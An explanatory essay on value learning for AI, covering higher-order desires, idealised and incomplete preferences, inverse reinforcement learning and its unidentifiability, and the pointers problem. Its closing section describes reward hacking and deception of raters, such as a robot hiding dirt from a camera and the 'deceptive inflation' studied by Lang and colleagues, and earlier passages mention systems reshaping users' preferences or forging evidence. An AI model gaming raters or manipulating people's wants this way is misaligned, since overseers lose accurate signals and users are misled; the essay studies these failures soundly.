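In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew attention to desires about desires. According to Pomona College's course notes on his paper, a *second-order desire* is a desire to have some desire, and a *second-order volition* is a desire that some desire be the one that moves you to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving, to understand it, without wanting to take the drug. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. Frankfurt also compares two addicts. One wants his craving not to move him, but it does. The other has never considered which of his desires should move him. Both take the drug, but only the first does so against his will.

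Joan is like the first addict. Frankfurt was explaining free will, but David Lewis later used the same structure to explain valuing. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he said that to value something is to desire to desire it. On that account, Joan values stopping, whatever she does in the mornings.

It is unclear why a desire should have more authority because it is about another desire. Suppose Joan's wish to be rid of the craving comes from her mother, who thought smokers were weak, and Joan wishes she could stop caring what her mother thought. This third-order desire opposes her second-order one. If the higher-order desire always wins, a fourth could overrule the third. If it doesn't, we need some other reason why her wish to quit outranks her craving. Watson looks to where a want comes from and what part it plays in the person's whole system of desires and ends. The philosopher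 Thomas Scanlon similarly suggests that a desire may be truly ours because of its role in our lives or its relation to our other desires. Joan's wish to quit passes this test if it fits with her running, her savings and her hope of meeting her grandchildren, but does worse if it only reflects her mother's opinion of smokers.

Joan could also end the conflict by giving up her wish to quit. *It's Easy Being Free* points out that people in her position may revise their second-order volition to fit the craving, and that this could even be the more rational course. A coach could make Joan's desires agree either by helping her quit or by persuading her to be a contented smoker, so we must want more for her than agreement between her desires.

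### What Joan would want if she knew more

Joan may also be wrong about cigarettes, or about what life without them would be like. Her *idealised preferences* are what she would want with better information and more reflection. Peter Railton, in *Facts and Values* (1986), addressed the closely related question of what is good for a person. He defined it as what she would want her actual self to want if she had full and vivid knowledge of herself and her situation and made no errors in reasoning. The definition refers to her actual self because a fully informed Joan might have lost the craving and have no use for nicotine patches, but could still want the actual Joan to wear them. Lewis's theory includes a similar condition, that a thing is a value if we would want to want it after imagining it as fully as possible. Joan would have to imagine both the breathless years at the end and thirty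 years of coffee without a cigarette.

Yudkowsky extended the idea to all of humanity. He proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out people's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wished to be, and had grown up further together. In one of his examples, Fred hates Steve and decides to murder him, telling himself that Steve is a danger to others. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he would be horrified at the plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition. Joan's craving is like Fred's hatred, because she doesn't want to have it and would not ask for it back.

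The harder such a conclusion would be to explain to the person now, the less Yudkowsky trusts it. Joan, for example, would agree at once that she would be glad to have quit. But if our distant descendants would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, he thinks that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, though a good reason not to destroy the cheesecake we have.

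Reflection may not lead to a single answer, because the order in which Joan hears arguments can change her conclusion. Suppose she gives her later years a weight between 0 and 1 against present pleasures. The weight starts at 0.5, and she will quit smoking if it ends above 0.5. One argument, that the old woman she will become is as much Joan as she is tonight, moves the weight halfway to 1. Another, that a life spent guarding against death is hardly lived, halves it. If she hears them in that order, the weight rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375, and she keeps smoking. In the opposite order, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625, and she quits.

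Both Joans have heard all the arguments, and neither has made a mistake. Hearing the arguments again wouldn't settle Joan's weight, because if she keeps alternating between them, it ends up swinging between one third and two thirds forever. With real people, an argument usually loses force as it becomes familiar, but then whichever argument came first may count for more. Yudkowsky accepts something similar about Fred, a hunter-gatherer in his story who would need years of education before he could design an AI. If chance events had gone differently during those years, Fred would probably have designed a different AI.

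Defenders of idealisation answer that the routes needn't lead to the same preference in every case. Joan will see a doctor about a persistent cough, whichever argument she heard first, if going requires her to put a weight of only 0.1 on her later years. We can then say that she has an idealised preference for one outcome over another whenever every route leads her to prefer it. This is weaker than a hypothesis in *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, an online essay, that each person's values would converge on some utility function given appropriate time and resources for reflection. Yudkowsky's proposal already allows for disagreement. Where humanity's course isn't predictable, he wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide, and if the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, he wants it to fail visibly and safely.

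How often different routes of reflection lead to the same concerns depends on which routes count. One adviser would send Joan to a forum on rational thinking and another would send her to church. If routes through a cult or a hypnotist's office also count, very few of her concerns may survive on every route. Excluding these routes requires a normative assumption about what good reflection is, and the same assumption is hidden in the word "appropriate" in the convergence hypothesis. But the choice of routes hardly matters for some of Joan's concerns, such as her desire not to suffocate, which only a very unusual education would reverse.

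### Two careers and a small rise in pay

Agreement between routes gives a ranking with gaps in it, and people have gaps in their rankings even without idealisation. Suppose Joan could retrain as a lawyer or as a teacher, and after months of thought she ranks neither career above the other. The *small-improvement test* checks whether she is indifferent between them, as she would be between two identical tins of soup. If she were, adding $500 a year to the lawyer's salary would make her prefer law, because she prefers law with the extra money to law without it. She still doesn't prefer law to teaching, so she isn't indifferent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a *preferential gap*.

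No single utility function can represent Joan's preferences. Since she prefers neither career, the function would have to give law and teaching the same number. It would have to give better-paid law a higher number than law, and therefore a higher number than teaching. But then it represents her as preferring better-paid law to teaching, which she doesn't. A set of functions can do better:

| | Law | Law with $500 more | Teaching |
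|---|---|---|---|
| Function that stresses security | 6 | 6.1 | 4 |
| Function that stresses vocation | 4 | 4.1 | 6 |

We can say that Joan prefers one option to another only when both functions give it the higher number. Both give law a higher number with the extra pay than without it, but they rank law and teaching in different orders, which matches what she prefers and what she leaves open.

Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that such options may be comparable in a fourth way beyond better, worse and equal, which she calls being *on a par*. She compares Mozart's creativity with that of a terrible sculptor. Mozart is clearly better, but she then imagines the sculptor improving in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang holds that one tiny improvement can't make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. But the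 small-improvement test suggests that they aren't equal and that neither is better.

Chang's critics think her reasoning is suspiciously similar to the argument that removing one grain never stops a pile from being a heap. Some of them think "better" is vague here, as "bald" is for a man with thinning hair. Chang replies that we lose nothing by stipulating whether a borderline man is bald, whereas someone who chose a career by stipulation would leave a real question unanswered. On either explanation, it is not a fact that Joan prefers law, nor that she prefers teaching.

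Laboratory evidence suggests that cases like Joan's are common. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites a study by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants chose in patterns that standard models of rational preference do not allow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count the same study as evidence that people have incomplete preferences.

Some decision theorists reply that gaps are irrational because they leave a person open to exploitation. Joan might swap a law job that pays an extra $500 a year for teaching, since she doesn't prefer either, and then swap teaching for law at the old salary. She would end up $500 a year worse off, even though she didn't object to either trade. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following Elliott Thornley, point out that she can protect herself by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up.

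*Why Not Subagents?*, an essay on the same dispute, presents the argument that agents with gaps in their preferences will tend to make commitments that close those gaps. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the law firm will offer the higher salary, and Joan will learn the salary before she tosses a coin to choose between law and teaching. She then has a 45% chance of better-paid law, a 5% chance of worse-paid law and a 50% chance of teaching. She could instead commit to teaching whenever the salary is low, and to teaching four times in nine when it is high. This would give her a 50% chance of better-paid law and a 50% chance of teaching, which is an improvement. She would also act exactly like someone who is indifferent between teaching and better-paid law, and a utility function can represent that.

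However, the ranking Joan ends up with depends on the coin. If she had started by choosing teaching only 5% of the time, the best commitment with the same chance of teaching would be to take law whenever the salary is high and toss a coin when it is low. She would then act like someone who is indifferent between teaching and *worse*-paid law. The argument gives Joan a reason to adopt some complete ranking, but it doesn't show that she already had one. A system that learned either ranking would therefore have learned nothing more about what she cares about.

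### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI developers to stop treating preferences as the goal. In their view, a preference is only a judgment that one option is better than another, whereas the reasons behind it involve richer concepts such as health, honesty or beauty. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. First, Joan evaluates a cigarette in several ways, such as a pleasure, a danger to her lungs and a sign that something else controls her. She then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked, and finally she acts.

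The reasons behind a preference matter when something new comes along. If we know only that Joan prefers not smoking, we can't tell what she would think of nicotine gum. If she mainly fears for her lungs, the gum is a good solution. If she hates being controlled, it isn't, because she would still depend on nicotine. Sotala gives an example from American law, which once held that a landowner owned everything above the land to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. We can't settle whether planes may cross private land from the old preference alone, but we can from the reasons for owning land, since a plane high overhead barely affects the owner and free passage makes air travel possible.

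Preferences also change. Idealisation handles changes that come from learning, such as Joan's discovery that she sleeps better without nicotine. It doesn't help when she drifts into a new circle of friends, or deliberately takes up a different way of life, and her new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. It doesn't settle how to treat preferences that adapt to bad circumstances either, as Joan's might have if she had grown up in a town where everyone smoked and nobody expected to reach seventy. The system that is learning her preferences may also change them. If success means satisfying the preferences people express, a coach who turned Joan into a contented smoker would succeed completely. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that this standard can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets its way by shaping what they want.

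Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single learned score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade price against quality. For assistants with a wider role, they propose that everyone with a stake in the role negotiate standards suited to it. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects combined human preferences as the target. It would hold every system to a fixed minimum of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and allow variety above that. An assistant that followed such standards might tell Joan the truth about patches, help her quit when she asked, and never try to make her happier as a smoker.

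Defenders of preferences reply that nobody sensible offers utility theory as a description of how people behave. In the comments under *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, one of them calls it a theory of what we can coherently value on reflection. The commenter adds that no system could fully satisfy inconsistent preferences, so a utility function is a reasonable compromise. Where a person is badly inconsistent, the same commenter suggests treating her as several people and combining their preferences. This would mean combining the preferences of the Joan who bins the pack at midnight and the Joan who buys another at eight. But utilities can't be compared across people, so the two rankings don't determine how much each Joan should count.

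Another commenter loves their children and likes chocolate, but gets fed up with the children far more often than with chocolate. The preference for chocolate is more consistent but much less important, so a procedure that trusted the most consistent preferences would badly misjudge what this parent cares about. The compromise also doesn't suit Joan's choice of career, because her preferences there are incomplete rather than inconsistent. A system can fully respect them by not pushing her either way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that a system with a complete ranking of careers would steer people toward its top-ranked career before they had formed their own preference.

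But moving to norms doesn't remove the need to know what people care about. By any plausible standard, a good assistant should help Joan with her aims, so it must work out whether quitting is one of them. The norms determine how an assistant should treat Joan, but what she cares about is still a fact about her. The reasons behind her preferences are a better candidate for that fact. She minds being controlled, and would say so on most days if someone asked her calmly, which is as definite as any other fact about her.

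### Where there is one answer about Joan

What Joan chose or said on a given occasion is always definite. But a valuation based only on her choices and statements would include what she did on the mornings she regrets. Her second-order desires give one answer as long as they agree with each other, but none when her mother's influence brings them into conflict. Her idealised preferences are definite where every reasonable way of reflecting leads to the same conclusion, and leave a range of answers elsewhere. Her reasons determine what matters to her more definitely than how much each thing matters.

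All of these except her choices in the mornings and her remark at the party favour quitting over another thirty years at a pack a day, provided that her wish to quit isn't just something she picked up from her mother. A learned valuation that ranked the thirty years of smoking higher would be wrong about Joan. But none of them has to settle whether she would be better off as a lawyer or a teacher, or whether one cigarette a year at a wedding is worth the risk. A utility function must still rank such options or rate them equal, so even one that was right about everything Joan does care about would also assign her preferences she doesn't have.

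## Inferring values from behaviour

A system built to help Joan would have to work out what she cares about, mostly from what she does. The standard method is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for values that would make a person's behaviour sensible. It assumes that people mostly do what is best by their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without some such assumption, any behaviour is consistent with any values.

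### Working backwards from choices

In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers write a *reward function*, which gives each situation a number, and a machine searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total. The result is a *policy*, a rule for what to do in every situation. Later rewards usually count for less. With a *discount factor* of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives one step later counts as 9.

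Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and looks for a reward function under which that policy is optimal. Suppose a mouse at a fork can reach water at once on the right, or cheese one step later on the left, and always goes left. If it is acting optimally with a discount factor of 0.9, then 0.9 times the value of the cheese must be at least the value of the water. Every other option the mouse had adds a similar inequality, and any reward function that satisfies them all is a candidate.

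There are always many reward functions that fit the observed behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes the reasons for this. Some of these functions differ only in scale and zero point, like the two sets of numbers that described Ana's preferences. A reward function that gives every place the same number also fits whatever the mouse does, because no action could then be a mistake.

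Other candidate utility functions do differ, but the observer has seen too little behaviour to choose between them. If the left passage contains both cheese and a warm nest, the mouse may have gone there for either. The observer can test this by moving the nest. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can redesign the maze freely needs only a few experiments to remove all ambiguity of this kind, as long as the mouse behaves optimally in every maze.

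*What is ambitious value learning?* notes that much work on the method aims only at imitation. An engineer who wants a helicopter to copy a pilot's stunts doesn't need to care whether the inferred rewards are the pilot's own, but someone who wants to help the pilot does.

### What different evidence can settle

Observers can rarely rebuild a person's surroundings, so it matters which ambiguities are harmful. Skalse and colleagues call an ambiguity tolerable if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. By that test, demonstrations by a flawless driver are enough to produce flawless driving on the same roads. When outcomes depend on chance, choices between gambles are enough, but even error-free rankings are not, because they show only the order of outcomes.

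But a reward function that works in one place may fail in another. Suppose a baker uses an old oven that burns half her loaves. Her behaviour depends only on the average reward of using it, so these three sets of values fit equally well:

| Value of a good loaf | Value of a burnt loaf | Average in the old oven | Average in a new oven that burns one loaf in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
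| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If actions have different consequences in the new environment, the old data may put no limit on the inferred value of those actions. Combining two kinds of data helps if they leave different things uncertain, but most of the kinds Skalse and colleagues studied leave similar things uncertain as long as the environment stays the same. Watching the baker use several ovens would probably help more than asking her more questions about one.

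### Clara and the cake

So far the baker and the mouse have done what was best by their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R, which represents her values, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her good sense and also her biases, forgetfulness and weakness of will. A pair is *compatible* with her policy π if

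p(R) = π

They also assume that the observer knows π completely, including what the person being observed would do in situations that never arise, so watching her for longer cannot help.

Suppose Clara eats cake when she is alone and declines it in company. Here are three explanations:

| | Her values | Her planner | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shy cake-lover | Eating is worth 1 and declining 0, wherever she is | Picks the best option alone, but the worst in company, out of embarrassment | Encouragement to take a slice at parties |
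| Tempted dieter | Eating is worth 0 and declining 1, wherever she is | Picks the best option in company, but the worst alone, where nobody is watching | Keeping cake out of her kitchen |
| Contented Clara | Eating is worth 1 and declining 0 when alone, and the reverse in company | Always picks the best option | Nothing |

The shy cake-lover values eating at 1 and declining at 0. Her planner picks the 1 when she is alone, so she eats, and the 0 when she is in company, so she declines. The tempted dieter values declining at 1 and eating at 0, and her planner picks the 1 in company and the 0 alone. Contented Clara values eating at 1 when alone and declining at 1 in company, and her planner always picks the 1. All three descriptions predict Clara's behaviour exactly, yet a helper who believed the first would do nearly the opposite of one who believed the second. Observing her in new situations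 doesn't show which description is right, as it did for the mouse. Whatever Clara does when a friend offers her pie, each set of values can be paired with a planner that would have produced that choice.

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 generalises this by showing that, for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof simply uses the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Clara's behaviour is therefore compatible with her caring only about the number of pigeons in Lisbon, if her planner ignores her reward function. The theorem also shows that if a given planner can produce π at all, some reward function makes it do so. An economist who assumes that everyone is rational can therefore always find values that fit their behaviour.

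### The cost of guessing wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant that cannot identify Clara's values also cannot find a policy that does tolerably well whatever those values are. They use a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines whose reward signal may be wrong in unknown ways. The theorem concerns *regret*, the value a policy loses compared with the best policy. Whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function that fits the evidence gives it at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

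The proof compares a reward function with its mirror image. Suppose a reward function scores each of Clara's next 100 days between 0 and 1, and the assistant's best policy would earn 90 in total and its worst 10. The mirror image scores each day as 1 minus its original score. It also fits Clara's behaviour, since every reward function does. The best possible total is still 90, because the policy that earned 10 now earns 90. A policy that earns 60 by the original earns 40 by the mirror image, so its regrets are 30 and 50. The two regrets add up to 80 for any policy, so at least one of them is 40 or more, which is half the maximum regret.

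This is a worst case, and the proof does not show that the mirror image is likely. Everitt and colleagues were not surprised by their result, because they had allowed every possible kind of error, which leaves no connection between what the machine observes and the truth. They took it as a reason to state exactly what connection one assumes.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists also face endless hypotheses that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones, following Occam's razor. "Clara likes cake but is shy" sounds simpler than an explanation that combines pigeons in Lisbon with a planner that has her whole life written into it. A standard measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given thing. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some of the simplest pairs by this measure are absurd.

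Applying a planner to a reward function takes only a short instruction, so a program for any compatible pair is nearly a program for Clara's policy. It therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. But a few extra lines are enough to turn a program for the policy into any of these pairs:

- Everything is worth 0, and the planner outputs the policy regardless. Clara wants nothing and runs like clockwork.
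- Whatever Clara does in each situation is worth 1 and everything else 0, and the planner picks the highest number. Clara is perfectly rational, and when she dropped her keys down a drain she was doing exactly what she wanted.
- Whatever Clara does is worth −1 and everything else 0, and the planner picks the lowest number. Clara always does what she least wants.

Contented Clara is the perfectly rational pair applied to cake. The pair sounds sensible for cake but becomes absurd as an account of a whole life.

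A reasonable account must specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were, as well as the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's planner would include the size of every such bias. Behaviour does not determine these judgments. Americans and Indians explain the same actions in systematically different ways, and people disagree about whether the usual choices in Allais's lottery problems are irrational, with some changing their minds when they hear an argument.

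Suppose Clara's policy takes a million bits to write down, an absurd pair adds 100 bits, and a reasonable pair adds 10,000. A common rule halves a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit, so the absurd pair starts out 2^9,900 times as probable as the reasonable one. Observing her behaviour can never change that ratio, because both pairs predict it perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that reasonable pairs need many more bits than absurd ones, and they support this with examples but do not prove it.

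They do prove something about reversed values, given a programming language that can reverse a sign with little code. If a planner p and reward function R fit Clara's behaviour, so do −p and −R, and the second pair needs very little extra code. The planner −p reverses the sign of whatever reward function it receives and then acts as p would, so the two reversals cancel. The tempted dieter is the shy cake-lover reversed, apart from a constant added to her values. The reversed pair seems more worrying than the absurd pairs, because a system that chose the wrong sign would work against Clara at everything while predicting her perfectly.

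Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. One could count running time as well as length, since the perfectly rational pair looks slow if its planner simulates Clara once for each option to see which one scores 1. But a planner can recognise a reward function of that form and simulate her just once. One could also require the planner and the reward function to be equally complex, but a pair that treats Clara as clockwork in half of her situations and as perfectly rational in the other half can meet that requirement.

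The argument has a gap because it depends on the choice of programming language. In a specially designed language, the single character "0" could stand for the shy cake-lover while every other pair needed an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a reasonable language can reverse signs and pick out the largest number in a few lines, though there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". The gap is hard to exploit, however, because an engineer would already have to know Clara's true values to design a language that made them simplest.

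### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's view that one can't get from an "is" to an "ought" without extra premises. Behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". They conclude that any system that infers values needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about people's values or planners that observation alone can't supply. For example, one could assume that an action people later regret was probably a mistake.

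The comparison with Hume is rather loose. Whether Clara wants cake is a fact about Clara, and it does not imply that anyone ought to do anything. The theorem concerns the gap between what she does and what she values, so evidence about what goes on inside her might close part of it.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider evidence from brain scans in an appendix. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his were stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him, and have called because his confidence convinced her that he would win and be flattered. The two reward functions are exact opposites. Suppose we can read her thoughts as a program. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above 50%, she wants the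 money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below 50%, she wants to seduce him. But this inference works only if the parts of the program labelled "cards" and "chance of winning" represent those things, and brains have no labels. Brain scans would therefore reduce the assumptions we need without eliminating them.

The theorem also applies to what Clara says, because talking is behaviour and her policy already includes it. "I'd love some, but not in front of everyone" is evidence that she is a shy cake-lover only if we assume that she tends to be honest and to know what she wants, a modest assumption that few people would reject.

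One critic objected that the same proof would show that computers have no files. Any list of files is compatible with the electrical activity in a laptop, given a strange enough rule for reading files off the hardware. Nobody worries about this, because "file" means something close to "what appears when you open the file viewer". Perhaps "values" similarly means something like "whatever a person's actions promote better than most alternatives would". This definition is a good answer to anyone who concludes that Clara has no values. But it is also a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say we need, since it rules out the possibility that Clara always does what she least wants.

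People make such assumptions all the time, and they largely agree. If Clara keeps glancing at the cake while declining it, most of her friends will conclude that she is being shy, and she would probably admit it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem also applies to her friends, so people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. This is plausibly because evolution gave people similar abilities for interpreting each other's behaviour, which they also use on themselves.

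*dehumanisation errors*, an essay on learning values, considers the objection that if goals are only an observer's interpretation, nobody can be wrong about them. It replies that people share a way of understanding other minds, so someone who treats a prisoner as less than human may misread him by standards nearly everyone accepts. The essay notes that torturers get less true information than conventional interrogators do.

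Engineers can pass the shared assumptions on to a machine, often without noticing. Someone building a clickbait detector collects examples of headlines that people click on but don't really want to read, and her choices reflect her own sense of what readers want. This is fine for ordinary headlines, but riskier in situations unlike any that people have faced, because people may disagree or judge badly there too.

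### Values that support one another

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more hopeful about predicting people's values from a few correct inferences. He argues that many values depend on other values, so a sample can be used to predict the rest, even for disasters nobody has lived through. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He needs no record of the cousin's behaviour around scorpions, because a scorpion threatens health, and people generally value health.

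He proposes a formula for the value V of an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over the outcomes x that o affects

Here r(o) is what the outcome is worth for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of x, given the person's beliefs. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine. Suppose that flu is worth −100 to her and that she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected loss falls from 10 to 4, so the impact is 6. If the sore arm is worth −1, the vaccine is worth 5 to her. A system that only recorded vaccination as something Miriam finds rewarding would miss that she wants to avoid flu, and so probably also wants a well-ventilated office.

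This helps with a different problem from Armstrong and Mindermann's. De Font-Reaulx assumes that a system has already inferred some values correctly, using prior information about what people want and believe. His formula works just as well with every sign reversed. If flu were worth 100 to Miriam and the sore arm 1, the vaccine would be worth −5 to her, and she would still get vaccinated if she always did what she least wanted. A system can use the structure of human values to infer much more from a correct assumption, but it still needs that assumption. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open whether a system should help someone smoke if she values smoking only because she falsely believes it is harmless.

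Practical methods often build in such assumptions from the start. For example, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of the values that matter in a setting, such as simulated firefighting. Its method then learns what each value means in that setting and how much weight each agent gives it.

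### How accurate must the assumptions be?

An assumption about how people act on their values might be nearly right and still lead to badly wrong conclusions about what those values are. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examined the three standard assumptions. One is that people always choose optimally, and the other two are versions of the idea that people are less likely to choose worse options. The latter two are robust to several kinds of error, but none of the three is robust to even a tiny error in the discount factor.

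Suppose a person's true daily discount factor is 0.99 and the system assumes 0.98. At 0.98, a gain of 980 today and a cost of 1,000 tomorrow cancel out, so the system can add such pairs, of any size, to the inferred reward function without worsening the fit. But at the person's true factor, tomorrow's cost counts as 990, so each pair is a loss of 10. If the amounts are a thousand times larger, the loss is 10,000, and these meaningless pairs can outweigh what the person cares about. Skalse and Abate proved that the inferred reward function can be almost unrelated to the true one, however small the error in the discount factor.

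This too is a worst case, and a system biased towards small numbers might avoid the most extreme errors. But nobody knows people's discount factors to many decimal places, and much research suggests that people don't discount at a constant rate. Skalse and Abate conclude that anyone using the method to find out what people want should be cautious and check the results.

Annotators' mistakes raise a similar difficulty. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers feedback that is biased on some share α of cases. On those cases, annotators favour one option with probability 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, and γ is the value at stake. His working paper gives a lower bound on the loss that a system can guarantee after n comparisons:

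loss ≥ (γ/4) · e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε · atanh(2ε)

If 5% of cases are affected and ε is 0.1, the bound is about 17% of the value at stake after 100 comparisons and 0.4% after 1,000. Gaikwad also argues that if something flags the affected cases, about 4,600 comparisons would be enough to reduce the expected loss to 1%.

That second result does not follow from his definitions. Suppose that on a flagged medical question, 60% of annotators prefer answer A. In one of his two possible worlds, A is better and annotators favour the better answer 60% of the time. In the other, B is better and they favour the better answer only 40% of the time. Both worlds produce the same 60% preference for A, so we cannot tell them apart however many comparisons we collect. The lower bound still holds, but it is far too weak, because the loss may never shrink. A flag would help only if we also knew whether the annotators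 tend to favour the better or the worse answer, which requires an assumption about their planners.

People may also make mistakes because they are still finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries several film genres before discovering she enjoys thrillers most. They first assume only that her average loss from choosing the wrong films shrinks toward zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as she does by predicting that she will want whatever she chose last. But the observer can't learn the rest of her preferences. If she has only watched thrillers, she may dislike everything else or enjoy every genre equally.

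An observer can infer more if she keeps choosing films she likes less, with probabilities that depend in a known way on how much less she likes them. Suppose she eventually picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%. Under the standard formula with sensitivity set to 1, she values thrillers about 0.7 more than comedies (log(0.6/0.3)) and comedies about 1.1 more than westerns (log(0.3/0.1)). Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that such estimates become accurate if her beliefs about what she likes approach the truth quickly enough.

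Both models assume that experience corrects people's mistakes. Joan keeps throwing her cigarettes away and buying more the next morning, so a system that relied on either model would eventually infer that she wants to smoke.

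## Values that concern things people cannot observe

Joan also hopes that Helen, a school friend she lost touch with thirty years ago, is happy. Nothing Joan does will affect Helen, so Joan would make the same choices if she didn't care. She could tell a machine about Helen, but the machine would have to work out what her word "happy" refers to, and Joan could not check whether it was right.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that most human values concern things people cannot observe. People want certain things to actually be true, but those things are *latent variables*, quantities in a person's model of the world that she infers and never directly observes. The pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, such a variable corresponds to in the world or in a machine's model of it.

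### Helen's happiness and Joan's estimate of it

Wentworth imagines an ideally rational person, which sets aside the biases and lapses that made Clara hard to interpret. Her model of the world is a network of variables X, linked by cause and effect, and she picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

E[u(X) | do(a)]

Here do(a) means that she performs a, and u is her utility function. She observes a few of the variables, such as the light reaching her eyes. Most are latent, like trees, cars and other people's moods, and her utility depends mainly on the latent variables.

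Joan never has to calculate the whole of her utility function u. To choose between soup and salad, she compares only the parts of u that her dinner affects, so she can value the happiness of people she has never thought about. For the same reason, if Helen's happiness is a separate term in u, reversing its sign would not change any of Joan's choices.

A person's utility can differ from their estimate of it. Suppose Joan's utility is 1 if Helen is happy and 0 if she isn't, and Joan thinks there is a 70% chance that Helen is happy. Joan's estimate of her utility is 0.7, but the actual value is either 0 or 1. A machine could raise the estimate to nearly 1 by forging a cheerful letter from Helen, but the letter wouldn't make Helen any happier, so Joan's utility wouldn't change.

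Wentworth's main example is a machine that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. Unless the machine already treats this as important, the pictures probably won't show it, and she will rank that world as high as an otherwise identical peaceful one. If a few pictures do show mass graves, most likely in news broadcasts, she will rank those worlds low, and the machine may learn that she prefers genocides that aren't reported in the news.

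The machine could instead describe the actions it might take and ask her to rank those. This would work if she could foresee everything the actions would lead to, but she can't. Some actions may not even fit into her picture of the world, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a medieval farmer's.

### A clean room and a clean picture

Suppose a household robot can either clean a room, which works 80% of the time, or hide the dirt from the camera, which works every time. A rater who sees only the camera's picture gives 1 to a room that looks clean and 0 to one that looks dirty. Cleaning earns an average rating of 0.8 and hiding the dirt earns 1, so training on the ratings favours hiding the dirt. But the people who live there want the room to be clean, so for them cleaning is worth 0.8 on average and hiding the dirt is worth 0.

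A more suspicious rater doesn't solve this. If she thinks a clean-looking room is really clean with probability 0.9, she gives such pictures 0.9 instead of 1:

| Action | Average rating, trusting rater | Average rating, suspicious rater | Value to the residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| Hide the dirt | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

Both actions can produce the same picture, so her suspicion lowers both ratings by the same proportion. She would rate them correctly only if she already knew which one the robot takes.

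*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters of this kind in general. The rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to pick the option with the higher expected value given that belief. The standard training procedure treats her picks as judgments of what actually happened, so with unlimited comparisons it rewards a system for how good its conduct looks to her.

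Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong. A system shows *deceptive inflation* if it makes the rater overestimate its results by more than the best possible behaviour would, and also scores higher in training. With the trusting rater, a robot that cleans never causes an overestimate, while one that hides the dirt causes an overestimate of 1 every time. A system shows *overjustification* if it makes the rater underestimate its results by less than the best possible behaviour would, but gets worse results. Their example is a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan, but spends the full hour proving how much work there was.

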